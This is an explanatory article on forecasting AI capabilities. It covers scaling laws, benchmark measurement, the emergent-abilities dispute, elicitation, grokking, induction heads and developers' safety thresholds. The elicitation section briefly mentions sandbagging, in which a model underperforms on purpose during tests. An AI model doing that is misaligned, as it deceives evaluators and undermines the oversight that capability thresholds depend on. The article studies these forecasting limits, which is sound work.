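# Forecasting AI capabilities that appear late, in some measures only, or after deployment

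## What evaluators try to forecast, and why some capabilities surprise them

AI capability forecasting means predicting what an AI system will be able to do before anyone can observe it doing so. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn to predict the next word or word fragment (a *token*) in a huge body of text. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Forecasts come from the companies that build the models, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and independent research groups such as METR and Epoch AI. A forecast may cover a model still in training or one that nobody will build for a year or more.

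### Capability and score

Evaluators want to know a model's capabilities, but they can measure only its scores. A *capability* is something the model can do when used in at least one way. A *score* records how the model did on one test, with one set of instructions, one set of tools and one limit on effort. The test is usually a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

Evaluators learn much less from a model's failure at a task than from its success, because a different prompt or a better tool might have let it succeed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests establish only lower bounds on what a model can do. Their best example comes from computer security. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws called buffer overflows. Other researchers then gave the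 same model a better *scaffold*, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and a loop in which to act, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

A passing score is also limited evidence. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a 60% score on a standard question set helps predict how the model would do on similar questions, but is little help in predicting how it would do against a real target.

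### Three kinds of surprise

Some capabilities appear late, and a model may show no sign of them until it reaches a certain size or has trained for a long time. Similarly, a child learning to ride a bicycle may fall off for weeks and then succeed in one afternoon. A count of the child's successful rides would stay at zero until that day.

Other capabilities show up in only some measures. If a high jumper improves from 1.60 to 1.79 metres, measuring the height of each jump shows the progress, but recording only whether the jumper clears a 1.80-metre bar does not.

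Finally, some capabilities appear only after release, when users and developers write new tools for a model. Similarly, installing a new navigation program on an old smartphone lets it do a job that no test in the shop could have found.

### Scaling laws and the S-shaped curve

The main instrument of forecasting is the *scaling law*, a fitted curve that relates a model's performance to what went into it. The most common kind relates *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, to *pretraining loss*, the model's average error in predicting the next token. Lower loss is better. The usual form is a power law:

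L = E + A × C^(−a)

Here L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the loss that would remain with any amount of compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate E, A and a from small training runs, then extend the curve to a large one. If a = 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in compute halves the part of the loss above E.

On ordinary axes this curve falls steeply and then flattens, with all the small models crowded at the left edge. Taking logarithms turns the formula into log(L − E) = log A − a × log C, which is a straight line with slope −a. Researchers draw scaling laws on logarithmic axes because a straight line is easy to extend and a model that departs from it is easy to spot.

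Benchmark scores need a different curve, because a score cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1 and a straight line sooner or later does both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, start from a simple picture: a score rises roughly in line with capability, except where the test is far too hard or far too easy. Smoothing the corners gives an S-shaped curve, or *sigmoid*:

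score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(k − d)))

where k is the model's capability, d the benchmark's difficulty and s the steepness. When k equals d the model scores 50%. (On a multiple-choice test with four options the curve starts at 25%, the score for guessing.) There is an empirical reason as well. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), researchers fitted both shapes to pass rates during a later stage of training and found the sigmoid much more stable than the power law.

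*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that the power law itself can also produce an S-shape. Suppose an answer takes 50 tokens and the model must get every one right. If the loss per token is L, the typical chance of getting one token right is e^(−L). If we treat the tokens as independent, the chance of getting all 50 right is e^(−50L). With a = 0.3 and no floor, this gives the following values.

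| Compute (relative) | Loss per token | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.0000002% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.005% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 29% |
| 100,000 | 0.0125 | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00625 | 73% |

Consider an evaluator who has only the three smallest models and a test of 100 questions. The first two models will score zero. The third has about an even chance of scoring zero as well. The loss has halved at each step, yet the test results give no hint of it, and a line through three zeros predicts a fourth. In fact the next model scores 8% and the one after that 29%. (How many of the sudden jumps that researchers have reported come from arithmetic of this sort is a matter of dispute.)

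A score of zero also doesn't prove that a model lacks a capability, because a model with a true success rate of 3% will get every question wrong on a 100-question test about one time in twenty.

Changing the scale is a partial remedy. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing benchmark scores, replaces a percentage score s with its *log-odds*, log(s/(100 − s)). This spreads out the scores that bunch together near 0 and 100. On the log-odds scale, the step from 0.005% to 0.7% is as wide as the step from 0.7% to 50%. But a score of exactly zero has no log-odds, so the evaluator still needs many more questions or easier ones.

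Ho and colleagues combine 38 benchmarks of differing difficulty to place 179 models on a single scale. GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but GPT-2 is much stronger and scores higher on easier tests. On the newest and hardest benchmarks, nearly all results still fall in the low range where scores barely change as models improve. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how hard those benchmarks are, which would lead a forecaster who relied on the estimates to expect success too late.

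Forecasts can be very accurate once scores have risen above the floor. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), researchers predicted a model's score on CORE, a composite of many tasks. For each of 17 tasks, they fitted a power law from compute to the model's loss on the correct answers, then a sigmoid from that loss to accuracy. They then scaled the average up to the full benchmark. They left the largest model out of every fit and forecast a score of 0.3837 for it. Its actual score was 0.3865.

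### Elicitation

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show its best performance. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the common tools: prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break up a task, access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, scaffolds, and groups of model copies that criticise one another. Evaluators can also use *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. AISI cites research estimating that elicitation improves performance about as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance an evaluation recorded and the performance that better elicitation would have produced.

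The simplest tool is a larger *token budget*, the limit on how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than published tests usually allow. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, and raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields. A larger budget added almost nothing on HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

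The two large gains deserve some caution. The FrontierMath sample had 12 problems, and the gain had a stated spread of 11 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, half the attempts included a signal showing whether the model's answer was right, which real-world users seldom have. The gain was 15 points with the signal and 8 without it. Still, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, partly by solving harder tasks. If so, tests with a small fixed budget will understate each generation by more than the last, and a trend line through their scores will be too flat.

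Nobody knows how to tell when elicitation is complete. A model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. People also keep inventing scaffolds and tools after a model's release, so the gap between its tested and achievable performance can widen even though the model itself stays the same. AISI suggests that forecasters can make use of this, because what a current model does with a lot of help may indicate what a later one will do with little.

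### Why developers need forecasts

Much of the demand for forecasts comes from AI companies' safety plans. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first plan defined levels of dangerous capability, matched each with safeguards, and committed the company to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, most of which set capability thresholds and use model evaluations to check whether models have reached them. Such plans have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI.

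OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows why testing the finished model is too late for some purposes. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, because it could be stolen or cause harm while still inside the company. Safeguards take time to build, so OpenAI commits to starting on them when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes expectation part of a threshold itself. One test for automated AI research is whether Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress for which automation is a plausible cause.

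These plans assume that weaker *precursor* abilities appear before critical ones, so a company whose evaluators find a precursor still has time to act. Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets alert thresholds below the critical ones and calls the distance between them a safety buffer.

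*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines the assumptions behind using a precursor ability as a warning of a dangerous one. The dangerous ability must be impossible without the precursor, and the gap between the two must be longer than the interval between tests. Evaluators must also elicit the precursor properly and track everything that improves models, including new algorithms and better data as well as compute. Any of these assumptions can fail. A single underlying improvement might produce both abilities together, or a new scaffold might improve both at once. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some orderings are likely, for example that a model will write basic programs before it writes complicated ones with hidden back doors. But they argue that nobody can yet justify such orderings rigorously or say how long the gap will be.

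OpenAI's record in computer security bears on both points. In August 2025 its GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players break into prepared systems, and by November a successor scored 76%. In December, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High, as Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after a few days of tests it could not rule out Critical capability in an upcoming model, Astra. It confirmed that level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). High therefore came about six months before Critical, in the order the plan assumes. But the August warning came from tests on the same model that turned out to be Critical, and OpenAI had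 to pause some of its work on Astra while it tightened security.

### How to score a forecast

In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart found no track record for forecasts of this kind. Building one requires comparing forecasts with outcomes, and there are several ways to do this.

The most obvious measure of a forecast's accuracy is the size of its error. Percentage points are adequate for scores in the middle of the range but misleading near the bottom. A forecast of 46% against an outcome of 54% misses by 8 points, and so does a forecast of 1% against an outcome of 9%, but in the second case the odds of success were about ten times what the forecaster expected. A ratio is also more informative than a difference for quantities that grow by multiples.

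Careful forecasters give intervals and aim for the right *coverage*, which means that about 95 in 100 of their 95% intervals should contain the outcome. Width also matters, because a wide enough interval will contain any outcome. Ho and colleagues extend their trend to October 2028 and expect that models will then handle tasks that take a person 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Outcomes of 3 weeks and 29 weeks would both fall within that interval.

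*Lead time* is the time between a forecast and the event it predicts. OpenAI's December 2025 warning came about two months before its first High model. That was useful notice, but the warning included no date, so its timing error cannot be measured.

Evaluators judge alarms by how many were false and how many events they missed. Suppose they raise ten alarms, six of which prove right, and eight models in all cross the threshold. Their *precision* is 6 out of 10 and their *recall* is 6 out of 8. OpenAI says it wants both to be high, but improving one tends to worsen the other. A lower alert threshold gives more lead time and catches more models, but it also produces more false alarms. Google's framework lets the company reset the alert threshold if a model sets off an alert but proves to be still far from the critical level.

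A forecaster can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. *BAGEN* (2026) asked AI agents to predict whether they would finish a task within a budget, and to give a range for how much they would need. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Google's Gemini was the best model at the yes-or-no question, but its ranges contained the true value 8.8% of the time, the lowest rate of any model.

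## Sudden jumps on benchmarks and the dispute over measures

Forecasting from a trend assumes that smaller models show some sign of what larger ones will do. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that smaller models show no sign of some abilities. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of score against compute, the score for such an ability stays near random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rises quickly. They concluded that extrapolating from smaller models could not have predicted this rise.

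If AI models can gain abilities suddenly, as jumps in benchmark scores suggest, a dangerous ability could arrive with little notice. Critics later replied that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from models that developers have long since surpassed, but forecasters still have to choose what to measure.

### The jumps

Wei and colleagues gathered published results for several families of models. Models in a family share a design but differ in size, which is the number of *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Most of the results came from *few-shot prompting*, in which researchers show a model a few solved examples and then ask it a new question, with no further training.

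| Task | Models at or near chance | Models clearly above it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | Smaller GPT-3 and LaMDA models | GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters (2 × 10^22 operations of training compute); LaMDA with 68 billion (10^23) |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer (10^22) | Models with 70 to 280 billion (3 to 5 × 10^23) |
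| Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | GPT-3 and Chinchilla at every size (up to about 5 × 10^23) | PaLM with 540 billion (2.5 × 10^24) |

GPT-3 came from OpenAI, and the other named models from Google and DeepMind. On Word in Context, in the last row, GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected this was because it reads text in one direction only, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both. That diagnosis failed when the largest version of PaLM, which also reads in one direction, scored above chance.

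The scale at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. A compute threshold therefore applies, at best, only to models built in a particular way.

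### How a measure can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that models can improve smoothly at predicting each token while their benchmark scores jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p. An *exact-match* rule awards a point only if all ten are right, so the expected score is p^10, if we again treat the tokens as independent.

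Another measure, *token edit distance*, counts how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. Leaving aside additions and deletions, the expected count is 10 × (1 − p).

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact-match score | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
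| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two errors per answer and adds 3 points to the exact-match score, while going from 0.8 to 0.99 also removes about two errors but adds nearly 80 points.

The jump also looks sharper because short tests miss the weakest models' occasional successes, and because a model family may have few large models, which leaves wide gaps where the curve rises. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that on three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Three points are too few to show whether the score jumped or rose steadily between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

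Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they scored the longer answers by exact match, performance showed the familiar jump with size. When they rescored the same answers by edit distance, performance improved smoothly. They then generated many more questions and found that even the smallest model got sums exactly right more often than chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

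Next they examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many researchers, and a list of jumps that Wei had compiled by hand. More than 92% of the jumps on the list appeared under two measures: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives a point when the model puts its highest probability on the right option. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because jumps would cluster under those two measures anyway if BIG-Bench used them for most of its tasks. In a more direct test, LaMDA's jumps on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so that lower is better.

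Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps deliberately by changing the measure. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images that a network rebuilt to within a fixed error, the larger networks seemed to acquire the skill suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that some reported emergent abilities were probably artefacts of measurement, not that language models never have such abilities. Wei and colleagues had raised the same possibility in 2022. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer was already improving in small models whose scores were flat. But they thought this explained only part of the pattern, because some jumps occurred on multiple-choice questions, where there is no long answer in which errors could multiply. The smooth loss also didn't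 let them predict the scale at which the score would rise.

### From smooth measures back to whole tasks

The second of those objections matters most to forecasters. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one faulty line may not run. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best measure depends on what people want. Someone who wants to predict when a model will complete whole tasks can extend a smooth trend in p, but must then convert p back into a success rate, which magnifies errors.

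Say a forecaster predicts that p will be 0.95 and it turns out to be 0.97. For a ten-token answer, the forecast is 60% and the outcome 74%. For a hundred-token answer, the forecast is 0.6% and the outcome 4.8%, eight times as high.

The formula also treats the tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues say is untrue. Suppose a model answers half the questions perfectly and gets each token right with probability 0.8 on the other half. Its average per-token accuracy is 0.9, for which the table gives an exact-match score of 35%, but its real score is about 55% because its errors are concentrated in the harder questions. Two models with the same per-token accuracy can therefore complete very different numbers of tasks.

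Errors can compound across reasoning steps as they do across tokens. Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, built a benchmark of 100 questions that require several steps and some knowledge of Korean culture. Half ask for a date and take five steps. For example, a question might give an event's timing relative to a national holiday and ask for the lunar date three days after the event. The other half take up to seven steps and ask for a person's zodiac animal, which the model must infer from clues about ages, school years and polite forms of speech. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will answer about 3% of seven-step questions correctly. At 90% per step, it will answer about 48%.

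The weaker of the 20 models scored close to zero, and OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 45%. Son and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, identify the step where each wrong answer went wrong. For each step, they fitted a straight-line trend to the weaker models' results and used it to predict those of the best five. The predictions were accurate for every step except the last, where the best models did far better than the trend. Son and colleagues think the jump comes from accumulated errors rather than a new ability, because the last step of the zodiac questions is simple division.

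This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. If errors just accumulated, the curve should bend a little more at each step, so it is odd that the trend stays straight until the end. With 50 questions in each half, one answer changes the score by 2 points.

The position of the jump is also doubtful. It falls between the Korean model EXAONE 3.5 32B and the Chinese model Qwen2.5-14B, which has less than half as many parameters but was trained on about three times as much text. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by training text, so Qwen2.5-14B used only about a third more compute. A sharp rise over such a small increase in compute is probably due more to differences between the two developers' data and methods than to any compute threshold.

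### A threshold that survived smooth measures

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) supported Wei's other objection, about multiple-choice questions, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of compute, since a large model trained on little text and a small model trained on a lot may use the same compute but end up with different losses. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese.

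Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the question sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams called C-Eval, and a set of mathematical word problems in both languages. As a formula, with the score for guessing set to zero:

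score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here L is the pretraining loss, η is the threshold, and f(L) rises as the loss falls.

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures to answer the objection that the original measure had created the threshold. The probability that the model gave to the right option showed the same threshold. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they showed that it can improve without any progress on the questions.

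On four-option questions, a model that always answers A with complete certainty is right a quarter of the time and has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option a probability of 25% scores 0.75, which halves the error without using any information about the questions. So 0.75 is the score for guessing, and only results below that count as skill. Du and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the four LaMDA tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues had made the jumps disappear. They found that only the largest model beat guessing on those tasks, although they had to assume that the published scores were averages over the options.

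These results are stronger evidence that some abilities are hard to predict than that they arrive suddenly, because the scores climb gradually once the loss falls below 2.2. Du and colleagues used continuous measures only for the two sets of exams. They scored the mathematical problems by exact match alone, so multiplied errors could still explain the flat stretch in those scores.

A forecaster who already knew the loss threshold could use a scaling law to predict how much compute a model would need to reach it. But Du and colleagues found their threshold by training models that crossed it, and its value of 2.2 applies only to their mixture of text and their tokenizer.

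### Why the wrong answers matter

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues explained in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) how a multiple-choice score can be unpredictable even when the model's probability for the right answer is predictable. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4. If the other three options get 0.2 each, the model answers correctly. If one of them gets 0.5, it answers wrongly. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probability of the strongest wrong option as well as that of the right one.

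Using five model families and twelve benchmarks, they measured how closely the result on each question followed training compute at each stage of the calculation that leads to the final score. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the raw log-probability of the right answer followed compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they rescaled the probabilities of the answer options to add up to 1, which makes the result also depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Marking each answer as simply right or wrong reduced the share further.

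The Brier score, the smooth measure that had removed LaMDA's jumps in 2023, also depends on the wrong options, so it was not enough to make multiple-choice results predictable. Averaging over many questions does not cancel out their effects, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them is a serious rival to the right answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggested fitting a separate trend to each wrong option of each question. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow, which is encouraging. But for any given probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They left open whether such trends would be reliable.

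### Scores that fall before they rise

Some scores get worse as models grow, which researchers call *inverse scaling*. If the scores recover in still larger models, the pattern is called *U-shaped scaling*. Accuracy can follow this pattern even when the probability of the right answer keeps rising, because a wrong answer can temporarily overtake it. For example, three models of increasing size might assign probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60 to the right option, and 0.08, 0.30 and 0.35 to the most tempting wrong one. The small and large models would answer correctly, and the middle one wrongly.

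TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, is a well-known example of performance falling as models grow. Wei and colleagues report that larger GPT-3 models repeated human falsehoods more often than smaller ones did. DeepMind's Gopher later scored more than 20 points above chance, but only in its largest version, with 280 billion parameters. Gopher belongs to a different model family and was tested on a multiple-choice version of the benchmark, so the two results do not form a single U-shaped curve, although they are often read as one.

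In a clearer case, researchers at Google fine-tuned models on many tasks phrased as instructions, to see whether the models would follow new instructions better. Models with 8 billion parameters or fewer got worse, while a model with 68 billion improved. A developer who had tried the method only on small models would have had good reason to abandon it. Soon afterwards, another group got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design, so size was not the only factor.

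A steady decline in scores misleads forecasters more than a run of zeros does, because it looks like a trend, and extrapolating it predicts the wrong direction of change. Zeros at least look uninformative.

### How often a simple trend holds

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how common such irregular patterns are. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of many sizes on several collections of text. For each task they checked whether the scores followed

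score = a × e^(c × L) + b

where L is the model's loss on a *validation* text, one that developers keep out of training, and a, b and c are constants. If the formula holds, a graph of the score against e^(c × L) is a straight line.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, fitted closely. Among the other 28, some scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, or showed no trend. Others were too noisy to extrapolate, or stayed low and then rose in an S-shape.

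Changes that look harmless could alter the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 and RedPajama, two large collections made up mostly of web pages. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage, both sets of models gave the same curve when validation loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on computer code instead, the C4 models appeared much better. On CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, the same switch reversed which collection seemed better.

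They also compared ten tasks with results from a second study, which used some of the same training text but different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in the first study but followed a clean line in the second. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend only in the first study, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses to show one.

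The 39% describes 46 tasks from one study, not AI benchmarks in general. Lourie and colleagues state no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another reader of the same graphs might sort some of them differently. The comparison of set-ups is the stronger result. It means a forecaster can't rely on a trend from someone else's paper without checking that it holds for their own models and version of the test.

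### The dispute in 2026

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, review the evidence and conclude that a careful choice of measure removes some of the irregularity in benchmark results, but not all of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review from the same month, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Some of the remaining irregularity may be due to chance, since two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models with different abilities.

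Lourie and colleagues also found that the small models forecasters usually start from are very sensitive to settings chosen before training, such as the *learning rate*, which controls how much the model changes at each step. Among models with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% among models with 134 million. When the researchers tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 it was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Most developers try far fewer, so poor tuning may hide some trends that seem to be absent. However, the experiment measured loss, and nobody has yet shown how many irregular benchmark scores would become regular with better tuning.

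Lourie and colleagues rely on a stronger version of what Du and colleagues observed. In this version, models trained on the same data have equal capabilities whenever their pretraining loss is equal. They add that those capabilities may still be hard to predict. Scaling laws can predict the loss fairly well, so the forecaster's remaining problem is to predict which tasks a model could do at a loss no model has yet reached. This requires methods that find a signal while small models still score zero.

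Other researchers dispute what "emergence" should mean. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary range, changed abruptly at the same point, and interprets this as a real reorganisation inside the model. Krakauer and colleagues argue that a jump in a score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. In physics, they note, a liquid's flow emerges from the motion of its molecules because a few quantities, such as mass and pressure, can replace a description of every particle. Nothing has to happen suddenly. By that standard, researchers would have to look inside the network for new and simpler structure, which no benchmark score can reveal.

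## Late learning within a training run and chance differences between runs

The jumps described so far appeared when researchers compared finished models of different sizes. An ability can also appear suddenly while a single model is training. If researchers repeat the run and change only the *random seed* (the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data), the second model may learn it much later or never. Evaluators usually see one run of each model, so they can't tell how much of its result was chance.

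### Grokking

*Grokking* is a long delay between a network fitting its training examples and getting new examples right. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it, in *Grokking*, in small networks that learned to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table held the results of division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round at 97 as hours on a clock do at 12. The network trained on half the entries. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs didn't show that 6 follows 5.

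Within 1,000 *steps* (a step is one adjustment of the network's parameters), the network reproduced the half of the table it was trained on almost perfectly. On the other half, it improved very little until about step 100,000 and came close to a perfect score only near step 1 million. An evaluator who stopped at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network had only memorised its training entries.

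The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. Power and colleagues also tested a different table, for combining rearrangements of five objects. When the network saw only 25 to 30% of the entries, withholding one more percentage point of the table meant it needed 40 to 50% more training steps to do well on unseen entries. With much larger shares, scores on seen and unseen entries tended to rise together.

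Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during such a delay. Their network learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the possible pairs and generalised after about 10,000 passes through them. It treats each number as a rotation around a circle, and adds two numbers by making one rotation after the other. It does this at five speeds, or frequencies, and picks the answer that fits all five. The network could only guess when the researchers deleted those five frequencies, but did slightly better when they deleted all the others.

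They could then go back to earlier copies of the network and measure how well it did with only the five frequencies, and how well without them. Training turned out to have three phases:

1. The network memorises the training pairs.
2. The rotation mechanism grows alongside the memorised answers, while accuracy on new pairs stays low.
3. *Weight decay*, a training rule that keeps shrinking the parameters, removes the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs shoots up.

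The mechanism was therefore complete before the test score jumped. A forecaster with the right internal measure could have watched it develop, but Nanda and colleagues built that measure by reverse-engineering the fully trained network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, says researchers usually work in this order. The third phase can't explain every case, because the division network of Power and colleagues trained without weight decay.

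More recent studies try to predict grokking from the training set-up. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits a power law for grokking's starting time to 384 combinations of settings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses measured memorisation and generalisation times to predict which model sizes will show a delay between the two. It correctly predicted that the range of sizes that grok consistently would narrow as the modulus grew. At moduli 193, 197 and 199, no size in the sample grokked with all ten seeds.

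Language models see most of their training text only about once, so it was unclear whether they grok at all. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten *checkpoints*, or saved copies, of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They found many small delays at different times instead of one large one. In each, the model's loss on a group of training texts settled some time before its scores on related benchmark questions rose. Part of the sharpness of these rises comes from the method, because they grouped questions by the checkpoint at which the model's answers became consistently right, and any group chosen this way will show a rise at about that checkpoint.

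### Induction heads

The best-studied sudden change in language models happens early in training. It involves *attention heads*, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that together copy repeated patterns. Suppose a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and the word "Ada" comes up again. The model can predict "Lovelace" in two steps:

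1. A *previous-token head* has already attached to each word a record of the word before it, so "Lovelace" carries the record "came after Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", an *induction head* in a later layer searches for a word with that record, finds "Lovelace" and raises its probability.

The second head depends on the first one's output, so a one-layer model cannot form this circuit. Olsson and colleagues confirmed this, then altered the design so that a head could use the preceding token directly. With that change, one-layer models too learned to use earlier text.

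To measure the effect, they compared a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. A model that makes good use of the earlier text should predict the later token better. The difference was below 0.15 *nats* (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. It reached about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. For large models, the whole change happened in the first 1 to 2% of training.

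The formation of induction heads also left a visible bump in the overall loss curve. This is unusual because the loss averages over all kinds of text, and an ability such as arithmetic affects too little of that text to show up. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models, the models benefited less from earlier text when predicting later text. They did not run this test on their full-scale models, where the evidence was mainly correlational. In those models, the heads and the benefit appeared at the same time.

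Two training settings largely determine when induction heads form, as Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found. Their formula is

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where U is the number of steps before the heads start to form, B the number of passages the model reads at each step, and C the length of a passage in tokens. Doubling B reduces the number of steps by about 23%, but the model reads about 55% more text before the heads form. Predictions and outcomes had a correlation of 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

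Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their set-ups with two more seeds each, and the timings were close together. But the formula gives the same forecast for all runs with identical settings. Even if those runs differed by several hundred steps, a correlation across settings that vary this widely could still be very high.

### Two clusters of outcomes

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times to see how much depends on chance. In their main experiment, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 random seeds at each model size and varied the size by adding layers or by adding attention heads to each layer.

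At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, with some runs scoring near zero and others scoring high. As the models grew, the share of runs scoring above 20% rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. But the most common score stayed near zero and then jumped. A researcher who trains one model per size will usually get a score close to the most common one, and so will usually report a jump.

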